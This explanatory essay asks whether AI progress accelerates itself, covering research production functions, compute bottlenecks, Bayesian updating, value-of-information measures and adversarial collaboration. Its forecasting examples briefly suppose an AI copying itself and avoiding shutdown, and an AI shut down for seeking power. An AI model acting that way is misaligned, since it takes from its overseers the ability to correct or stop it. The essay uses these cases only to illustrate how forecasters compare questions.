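# Observations that could settle whether AI progress is accelerating itself

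## What do the two camps disagree about?

AI systems improve when developers give them more compute or find better software. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas. Software here means algorithms, training data and techniques that get more out of a finished model. Researchers track software progress as software efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. For example, if a new method lets a laboratory match last year's model with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled.

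The two camps disagree about whether research done by AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating without matching growth in other inputs. Supporters of the self-acceleration account think it can. Supporters of the input-driven account think progress depends mainly on growth in compute, staff, data and money, and slows when that growth slows. This dispute is narrower than the argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that a machine that beats people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument has new weight because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of improving software, nearly all of which people did until recently.

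### Helping, speeding up and sustaining

People on both sides agree that AI helps AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, which found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two larger, more recent figures. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. But it is not unusual for a technology to contribute to its own improvement, since computers have helped engineers design computers for decades.

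AI's help to engineers does not necessarily speed up AI progress as a whole. An engineer who merges eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because research involves other tasks and needs inputs other than labour. For example, if an experiment needs three weeks on a cluster, faster coding does not shorten that time. Self-reports also tend to overstate the gain. Anthropic engineers put their own at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Still, the sceptics accept that there is some speed-up. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, leans against an intelligence explosion but writes that progress "would definitely speed up" if AI took over AI research.

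The two camps disagree about whether the speed-up sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep capabilities accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory that doubled its staff overnight would move faster at first, but it would also run out of easy discoveries sooner, and without further hiring its pace would fall again. An AI workforce avoids this slowdown only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Full automation does not guarantee that, which is the gap in Good's argument. Progress could still slow down even if AI systems did every research task.

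### The research production function

Most of the formal work on the question uses one equation, adapted from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones of how research produces new technology. Write A for software efficiency and F for total research input, which combines labour L and research compute K. Then, up to a constant that sets the units,

growth rate of A = F^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress changes with research effort. When it is below 1, doubling F less than doubles the pace, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of gains that a field can make only once, such as removing duplicated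 text from training data or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once, so if r is 2, efficiency doubles twice. For A to grow at a steady rate, F^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This means λ times the growth rate of F equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of F.

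In the simplest form of the input-driven account, a high r only makes software improve faster for a given growth in inputs, as long as F consists of human researchers and purchased chips. If F stays constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, for any positive β.

If AI labour replaces human labour and the stock of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software reduces the computation each copy needs. (Most published measures of software efficiency concern training a model rather than running it, so this step involves an assumption.) If labour is the only input that matters, A replaces F in the equation, and the growth rate becomes A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). When λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, every rise in A raises the growth rate. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and when r is below 1, it falls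 towards zero.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the same logic with made-up numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the two researchers need three months and the four who follow need four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, each later doubling arrives sooner. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if the number of papers per doubling more than doubles each time.

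### Where compute enters

The story leaves out experiments. AI researchers test their ideas on chips, so a million extra researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. Compute elasticity measures this constraint as the percentage rise in effective research input when research compute rises by 1 percent and labour stays fixed.

The simplest way to build it in is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which F = K^ε × L^(1−ε) and ε (epsilon) is the compute elasticity. Hold K fixed and let AI labour grow with A. Research input now grows only as A^(1−ε), the growth rate of A becomes A^(λ(1−ε)−β), and self-sustaining growth requires

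(1 − compute elasticity) × r > 1

With a compute elasticity of 0.5, r would have to exceed 2. A value of 1.5, comfortably above the threshold when only labour counts, would end in a fizzle. (Both numbers are illustrations.)

Cobb-Douglas keeps the compute elasticity constant no matter how unbalanced the mix of inputs becomes. This is convenient but may be wrong, because AI labour could outgrow the supply of chips by a factor never seen in the data. Whitfill and Wu also derive the condition for the other cases. In the notation used here, with compute fixed and AI labour growing in step with A, their results are as follows.

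| How labour and compute combine | Compute elasticity as AI labour grows | Condition for self-sustaining growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour can readily replace compute | Falls towards 0 | r > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | Stays constant | (1 − compute elasticity) × r > 1 |
| Each is of little use without the other | Rises towards 1 | β below 0: ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very demanding. If it held, a constant number of human researchers could already set off an explosion without any AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The likelihood of an explosion therefore depends heavily on which row describes a real laboratory, and their data from four AI companies supported the top row under one specification and the bottom row under another.

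The bottom row also allows an acceleration that starts and then stops. Early on, while compute is plentiful relative to AI labour, the elasticity may be low enough for growth to accelerate. As AI labour increases, the elasticity rises and growth stops accelerating. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one version, in which labour and compute are mild complements. In that version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress to at most about 30 times its current level, though the rise to that limit would look very much like an explosion to people living through it.

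### Who holds which view

Eth and Davidson give the fullest account of the self-acceleration view. They find it "at least decently likely" that once AI can do all of AI research, software progress would keep accelerating on constant hardware unless people choose to stop it. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. Their simulation holds compute constant throughout.

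Eth and Davidson give several answers to the compute objection. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and end each one as soon as its result is clear. Work could also shift towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts or scaffolding (the surrounding programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks). The months it takes to train a new model are a separate obstacle, but Forethought expects developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson concede that past researchers may have relied on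 easy discoveries that became available at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out if the hardware stopped growing.

The opposing arguments come largely from people at or near Epoch AI. According to one Epoch post, which Forethought quotes in order to answer it, if labour and compute are complements, an acceleration driven by software "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the first of Eth and Davidson's answers. If the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the largest current models, the number a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by the compute of one frontier training run. On this view, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but the experiments worth running grow by the same factor, so the laboratory can't run more of them.

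Much of the argument then depends on the second answer, extrapolation from small runs. If AI researchers got steadily better at predicting large results from small tests, they could escape the fixed ratio. A central question in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is therefore whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

Ho points to another bottleneck, training compute. Some innovations yield small gains in small models and very large gains in large ones, so part of what researchers have measured as software progress may come from scaling up a few old ideas. That part would stop if training compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers were at work. But Ho is not confident in this view, and his summary at Epoch AI is that "nobody really knows." He notes that progress through better data may avoid this bottleneck.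 He also thinks software efficiency has been rising faster than earlier studies of r assumed, which favours the self-acceleration account, and he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15 percent.

### Views in between

Tadepalli objects to counting AI researchers as if quality and quantity were interchangeable. He doesn't believe that enough first-year computer science students add up to one outstanding researcher, as the usual model implies. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations that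 vary the uncertain quantities. The simulations leave out the compute that experiments and training need, which is the other camp's main objection, and accounting for it would lower that figure.

Cunningham and colleagues judge that AI progress is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration. They put the threshold for one at a 15 percent increase in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent per point, by taking the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported at face value and spreading it over the 16 points by which models improved in the same period. They call the calculation rough and think the figure is rising.

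Other feedback loops run through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. Both are slower than the software loop, because training a new model takes about three months, while getting a new chip design into production takes many months and building a new factory takes years. Yet both may be stronger, since twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories. The essay's very rough odds of accelerating progress, setting aside obstacles such as regulation, are about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip design added and 90 percent with chip production as well. A more ordinary loop is already operating, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute.

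These loops don't fit neatly into either account. Compute grows, as the input-driven account requires, but partly because AI has improved. Someone who believes that the software loop alone will die out can therefore still expect AI to accelerate its own progress eventually, over years and through physical construction. The dispute that matters in the near term is about the software loop, which could run within months on existing chips.

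### Why fast progress does not decide it

Both camps expect progress to be fast for now, and both allow for a period in which it speeds up, so their views are hard to tell apart. In an illustration using Eth and Davidson's arithmetic, software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. With r at 0.7, below the threshold, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still amounts to a roughly 30-fold gain in under a year. With r at 3, they take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. These two paths are easy to distinguish, but only once AI has taken over the research and only if compute stays constant.

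Before that point, the two camps' forecasts are similar. Each newly automated research task adds labour, so progress speeds up whatever the value of r. Compute is growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the equation, steady compute growth keeps software efficiency rising at a steady rate even when r is too low for growth to sustain itself, because the extra compute offsets the extra difficulty. A run of impressive models is therefore roughly what either camp would have predicted. Their forecasts diverge when either AI labour or compute stops growing while the other continues, but so far the two have grown together.

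## What makes an observation able to move both camps?

An observation helps to settle the dispute if it is much more likely on one account than on the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation if the self-acceleration account is true, divided by its probability if the input-driven account is true. A run of impressive models has a ratio close to 1, because both camps predicted it, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. An observation is diagnostic if its ratio is much larger or much smaller than 1.

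### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule determines how far an observation should move someone. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

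Suppose supporters of the self-acceleration account give it a probability of 80 percent and sceptics give it 10 percent. For simplicity, both camps treat the input-driven account as the only alternative. A laboratory holds its compute constant for a year to see whether its software progress speeds up anyway. Both camps agree that a speed-up is 60 percent likely if the self-acceleration account is right and 5 percent likely if the input-driven account is right, so a speed-up has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of self-acceleration.

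If progress speeds up, the supporters' odds on self-acceleration rise from 4 to 48, a probability of about 98 percent, and the sceptics' odds rise from 1/9 to 12/9, or about 57 percent. The probability of seeing no speed-up is 0.40 if AI progress is accelerating itself and 0.95 if it isn't. Seeing none would therefore multiply each camp's odds by about 0.42, making both less confident in self-acceleration.

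| | Supporters | Sceptics | Gap (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Progress speeds up | 98% | 57% | 41 points |
| Progress does not speed up | 63% | 4% | 58 points |

A speed-up would be stronger evidence than its absence. A speed-up would be hard to explain on the input-driven account, but its absence is easy to explain on either account, since there is a 40 percent chance of seeing no speed-up even if the self-acceleration account is true. A negative result can count heavily against a view only if its supporters were confident of a positive one. If the probability of a speed-up had been 0.95 on the self-acceleration account and 0.05 on the input-driven account, the ratio would have been 19 for a speed-up and 1/19 for its absence, and a negative result would have lowered the supporters' confidence in self-acceleration from 80 percent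 to 17 percent. Errors in measuring software progress pull both ratios towards 1.

### Why agreement on the evidence is not agreement on the answer

The sceptics moved 47 points and the supporters only 18, but both multiplied their odds by 12. The two moves were the same size in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds by 12 always adds the same amount to their logarithm. I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the intelligence explosion, called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. In base-10 logarithms, a ratio of 12 has a weight of about 1.08. The supporters' log-odds go from 0.60 to 1.68 and the sceptics' from −0.95 to 0.12, so the gap between them stays at 1.56.

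An observation whose ratio both camps accept can therefore never bring them closer in log-odds. It can bring them closer in probability by pushing both towards the same end of the scale, because a given step in log-odds becomes a smaller step in probability as someone approaches 0 or 100 percent. A shared ratio moves both camps in the same direction, so it can't bring the supporters down to 50 percent while bringing the sceptics up.

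Weak evidence can even push the two camps slightly further apart when both update correctly. If they agreed on a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the supporters would move to about 85.7 percent and the sceptics to about 14.3 percent, widening the gap from 70 points to 71.4. In this illustration, evidence for self-acceleration narrows the gap only if its ratio is above 2.25.

Reaching agreement takes much stronger evidence. For both camps to reach at least 90 percent, the sceptics' odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, which takes a likelihood ratio of 81. Even an observation that was certain under the self-acceleration account would need a probability of at most about 1.2 percent under the input-driven account. Bringing the supporters down to 10 percent takes a ratio of 1/36.

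One test is unlikely to be that strong, but several together can be if their results are independent under each account. Their ratios then multiply, so two observations with a ratio of 12 each give a combined ratio of 144, enough to take the sceptics to 94 percent. Two benchmarks that rise because of the same new model are not independent, and counting both at full strength would overstate the evidence.

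### What each camp can expect beforehand

Before the test, the sceptics can work out how likely they are to change their minds. They give self-acceleration a 10 percent chance, so their overall probability of a speed-up is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5 percent. A speed-up would raise their estimate of self-acceleration to 57 percent. The absence of one, which has an 89.5 percent chance, would lower it to about 4.5 percent. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is the sceptics' original 10 percent.

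For any observation and any starting point, a person's probability now must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If the sceptics expected the test to leave them at 20 percent on average, they would already have reason to be at 20 percent. They can expect the test to change their probability, but not to move it towards the supporters' on average.

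Each camp expects the test to move the other partway towards its own view, so both have a reason to want it. The supporters give a speed-up a 49 percent chance, so they expect the sceptics to end up at about 30 percent on average. The sceptics think a speed-up is unlikely and expect the supporters to fall to about 66 percent.

The averaging rule also limits how likely a large change of mind can be. Someone who gives a claim a 10 percent probability can't coherently see more than about an 11 percent chance of later giving it 90 percent or more, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 10 percent. This limit applied when Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), asked 22 forecasters what would change their minds about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic put the risk at 0.1 percent, and someone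 with that estimate can't coherently see more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it above 1 percent.

### Measuring how much an answer would teach

In the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute compared candidate cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's belief about the larger question in dispute. Its measure was value of information (VOI), or how much a person expects to learn about the larger question from the answer to a crux.

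U is the event in the larger question, and C is a positive answer to the crux. Participants gave three probabilities: P(U), P(C), and P(U given C), which is the probability they would give U after a positive answer. The researchers used the averaging rule to calculate the fourth, P(U given not-C), from these three.

VOI builds on a way of scoring forecasts, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If p is the right probability for an event, someone who replaces a forecast of q with p can expect to improve their log score by

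KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to the textbook section *Reference posterior distributions*, it grew out of Good's idea, when Kullback and Leibler took the mean of the log-likelihood ratio over the results an experiment might produce. VOI applies the formula to both possible answers and weights each by its probability:

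VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U given not-C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues preferred logarithms to plain percentage points because many of their participants gave very low probabilities. The researchers thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent.

Their example is a forecaster named Alice. She sees a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent. If it does not, her estimate must fall to 15.7 percent, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. In base-10 logarithms, the divergence is about 0.0080 if AI does copy itself and avoid shutdown, and 0.0027 if it does not. Weighting these by 0.35 and 0.65 gives a VOI of 0.0045.

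That number alone doesn't show whether the question is a good one, so the researchers compare it with the most Alice could learn. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of 0.217. The self-copying question has about 2 percent of that value, similar to the questions that ranked highly among the study's more worried participants. Alice's numbers imply that self-copying is 49 percent likely if the catastrophe is coming and 31.5 percent likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

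VOI also has an interpretation as a reduction in uncertainty. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question:

entropy = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when a probability is 0 or 100 percent and highest when it is 50 percent. Alice's entropy is 0.2173 before she has an answer and averages 0.2128 afterward. The difference, 0.0045, is her VOI.

The two quantities match only on average across the possible answers. If AI does copy itself and avoid shutdown, Alice moves from 20 to 28 percent, so she has learned something but become more uncertain. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a companion study that interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI risk, equates the two quantities for a single answer in a footnote. Alice's case shows that this is wrong.

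The approach goes back at least to *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956), which adapted Claude Shannon's work on communication to measure how much an experiment teaches when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than make a decision. VOI is the same kind of quantity, so despite its name it does not measure how much money an answer would save or how much harm it would prevent.

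Lindley's measure and VOI both depend on what someone knows beforehand. In the illustration of the laboratory that holds its compute constant, the test has a VOI of about 0.050 for the supporters and 0.039 for the sceptics, although both accept the same likelihood ratios. These are 23 and 28 percent of the most that each camp could learn. Both percentages are much higher than Alice's 2 percent because a ratio of 12 is far larger than hers.

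### Striking events and informative questions

Suppose software efficiency rose a thousandfold in one month with no additional compute. As an illustration, say this has a probability of 1 percent on the self-acceleration account and 1 in 100,000 on the input-driven account. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, so observing it would raise the sceptics' credence in self-acceleration from 10 percent to 99 percent. Someone asked what would change their mind might understandably name an event like this.

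But the sceptics see only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of it. It will almost certainly not happen, in which case the likelihood ratio is 0.99 and they move from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The VOI for them is about 0.001, one-fortieth of that for the test with a ratio of 12. Ginebra (2007) argues in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that measuring the information in an experiment amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratio varies across the possible results. With a very improbable event, the ratio is almost always close to 1.

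Rosenberg and colleagues call events of this kind red flags if they would make someone much more worried. Their median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent after two AI-caused disasters of growing size, but gave those disasters only a 0.2 percent chance of happening by 2030. Red flags are therefore a poor basis for a test meant to settle a dispute by a certain date, though they are still worth watching for because a government that saw one would need to act.

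McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening, but the interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable ones. The researchers suspect that their interview technique encouraged this. When they turned the suggestions into precise questions, they sometimes loosened the conditions to make a positive answer more likely.

Loosening a condition makes the event more likely to happen but usually harder to tell apart from ordinary progress. Both camps would consider a thousandfold gain in a month very unlikely, a tenfold gain in a year more likely, and any gain at all nearly certain. The most informative threshold is somewhere between these extremes. Value of information (VOI) can help find it because it takes account of both the probability of the event and how much the event would shift beliefs.

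A question's value of information (VOI) can also be low because of a person's initial probability rather than the question itself. McCaslin and colleagues describe Adeeb, who gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance. He can see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning anything that would raise this to 0.1 percent. No question can have a high VOI for him, so both studies report VOI as a percentage of each person's maximum.

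### Measuring whether an answer would narrow the dispute

A question can teach two people a great deal and leave them just as far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer to a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. Disagreement here is what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For forecasts a and b,

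D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

With a little algebra, this becomes the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not-C) × D if not-C]

The two people may also disagree about P(C), so the researchers use a compromise. They convert each person's P(C) to odds, multiply the two, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. If VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux, and its answer should bring the two people closer together. If VOD is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and its answer should leave them further apart.

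In the study's appendix example, Alice is 99 percent sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and gives AI doom a 60 percent chance whether it comes or not. Bob gives AGI and doom a 1 percent chance each, but he would also put doom at 60 percent if AGI came. Their disagreement starts at about 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI came and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't, because Bob would then put doom at 0.4 percent. The compromise probability of AGI is 50 percent, which makes the VOD about 0.52.

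That figure depends heavily on the compromise, which neither of them believes. Alice is almost certain they will end up agreeing. Bob is almost certain that AGI will not come, and by his own probabilities the disagreement should grow slightly. A high VOD can therefore mean that two people are each confident of a different result, and that only one of those results would bring their views closer.

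The test with constant compute does better because either result would narrow the gap between the camps. Supporters put the probability of a speed-up at 49 percent and sceptics put it at 10.5 percent, which gives a compromise probability of about 25 percent. The test is expected to reduce disagreement from 1.09 to 0.84, so its VOD is about 0.25, or 23 percent of the initial disagreement.

This all assumes that both camps accept the ratio of 12. Suppose instead that the sceptics also give a speed-up a probability of 0.60 on the input-driven account, perhaps because the laboratory could still be working through ideas it discovered while its compute was growing. For them the ratio is then 1, the VOI is zero, and they stay at 10 percent whatever happens. The supporters still accept the original numbers, so they move to 98 percent if progress speeds up and 63 percent if it doesn't. The gap between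 the camps widens to 88 points in the first case and shrinks to 53 in the second. The VOD falls to about −0.46, so changing this one probability has turned a convergent crux into a divergent one.

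## How do opponents agree in advance on what each expects to see?

The sceptics in the last illustration explained away a speed-up by saying that leftover ideas could have produced it anyway. If they say this before the test, the two camps can argue about it or choose a better test, but once progress has sped up, nobody can tell whether they believed it all along. Adversarial collaboration addresses this problem by having opponents design a study together and record beforehand what each expects it to show.

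### The procedure

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) contains the best-known rules, adapted from an earlier protocol by Daniel Kahneman. A fuller procedure combines these rules with practices from debate and forecasting.

Each side begins by restating the other's view until the other accepts the wording. Otherwise, a sceptic might describe the self-acceleration account as the claim that AI speeds up research. Both sides already accept that claim, so testing it would not resolve their disagreement.

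Both sides then list possible cruxes. Mellers and colleagues ask participants to name results that would change their minds at least somewhat. Someone who can't name one is a poor candidate for the exercise.

The opponents next turn the cruxes into questions that an outsider could resolve. "Is software progress speeding up without more compute?" is too vague. To make it resolvable, they would specify a laboratory, a benchmark, two dates and the largest rise in research compute that still counts as no growth. They would also agree on what happens if the laboratory withholds the data.

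Each participant then writes down forecasts without seeing anyone else's. Participants need to record how likely they think the result is under each account, because an overall forecast doesn't show whether the result would change their mind. In the illustration with constant compute, the sceptics gave a speed-up a 10.5 percent chance overall. Someone who thought a speed-up 10.5 percent likely under either account would record the same overall forecast, but the result would not change that person's view of which account is right.

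They also name an arbiter, a trusted colleague who settles disagreements about the design and controls the data. Under the 2001 rules, the arbiter may publish with only one opponent if the other refuses to cooperate.

Before data come in, participants state what each possible result would mean, including the results they don't expect. The arbiter records these interpretations so nobody has to rely on memory later. Mellers and colleagues also tell participants to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, using the "hindsight wisdom" people tend to find when they dislike a result.

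### From Kahneman to Clark and Tetlock

Mellers and her two co-authors presented the method as new. Edwin Locke then told them that he had done something similar in 1988 with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed with each other about goal-setting. Mellers and her co-authors apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

Their own dispute concerned a famous error in judging probability. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination and social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled a stereotype.

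Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fit each description and worded the question clearly. Because "and" can add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", he proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the error.

Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Different groups of students judged different descriptions, so the error appears as a higher average estimate for the combined description than for bank tellers alone. In two of the three experiments, students also judged filler descriptions, such as "high school teachers".

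| Experiment | Bank tellers | Combined with "and" | Combined with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design, one filler item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's proposal, no filler items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's proposal, five filler items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the joint experiment and in his own, and Hertwig's held in the one he had proposed. Neither had foreseen this pattern. Both accepted afterwards that filler items lead people to compare descriptions, which makes the error more likely. But each could cite a favourable result, and they still disagreed about the original question. Kahneman wrote that two of the experiments had conclusively ruled out the explanation based on ambiguous wording. Hertwig replied that ambiguity explained the other experiment well and that it was too early to dismiss it elsewhere.

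Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated part of the study with 1,032 participants. They preregistered the replication, filing their plan before collecting data. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The error appeared for Linda, with no support for Hertwig's explanation, but it did not appear for a second character called James.

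Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania have since taken up the method. With two co-authors, they argued in 2022 that it stops scholars from choosing the methods most likely to support their own hypotheses. Both took part in Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. One side thought conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, another saw no difference, and a third thought extremists on both the left and the right were the most rigid.

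The opponents listed 44 measures of rigidity, rated each one independently and removed any that even one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people revise a political belief when they see evidence. A researcher who had not published first-authored work supporting any of the three positions analysed the data. Agreeing on a single measure narrowed the claim, since the results may not apply to rigidity measured in other ways.

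Across two studies totaling 6,181 participants, conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Extremists were also slightly more rigid in most comparisons. Bowes and colleagues concluded that broad claims of a strong link are probably unwarranted. But they had deliberately set no minimum effect size beforehand, planning to decide together whether the results mattered. Agreeing on a minimum in advance would have kept one side from calling such a small gap a real difference while another called it practically nothing.

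### Finding questions that matter to both sides

Double crux is a less formal way to find something worth testing. Two people who disagree look for one question whose answer would change both their minds. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian training organisation, taught this conversation technique in its workshops.

Suppose a supporter believes AI progress is accelerating itself because she thinks small experiments predict the results of large ones, and a sceptic disagrees because he thinks they don't. Each would switch sides if the other turned out to be right about small experiments, so they can investigate that question instead. This method, called double crux, needs no arbiter or numbers, and two people can try it in an afternoon. But they still have to design a test, and neither has committed to how they would interpret any particular result.

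Some disputes may have no double crux. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the questions most informative to forecasters worried about AI risk were fairly distinct from those most informative to the sceptics. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that one reason is that people who disagree often see the world differently. A question central to one person's reasoning may then have no place in the other's.

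The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees start with individual experts rather than a pair of opponents. For each tree, an expert names earlier events that would change their forecast on a distant "ultimate question". Each event splits the tree into two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't, and the expert's forecast differs between them.

McCaslin and colleagues tried this on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023, with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Nearer-term questions, some of which appear in *Conditional on the following events*, included whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years between 2023 and 2030, and whether anyone would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power.

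The researchers identified four questions as the most informative near-term indicators and put them on the forecasting site Metaculus. For each one, visitors could forecast the ultimate question twice, once assuming the answer was yes and once assuming it was no. The method is limited by the interviewees' preference for dramatic, improbable events. A tree also records only how much each expert would learn, so opponents still have to agree on a likelihood ratio. Conditional trees are therefore most useful for listing candidate cruxes.

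### A dispute about income that ended in agreement

In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried to explain two conflicting findings. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported, from more than 450,000 survey responses, that happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000. He used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated on their phones how they felt at that moment.

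With Mellers as facilitator, the two men first agreed that both studies had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's scale was more sensitive. They also agreed that the plateau was real and should appear in any adequate dataset. Both findings could be right if the plateau held only for an unhappy minority.

They also decided where the plateau should appear. Adjusted for inflation, the 2010 threshold was at or below $97,000, so they compared happiness below and above $100,000 in Killingsworth's data. The plateau appeared among the least happy people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile it became steeper, which neither man had anticipated.

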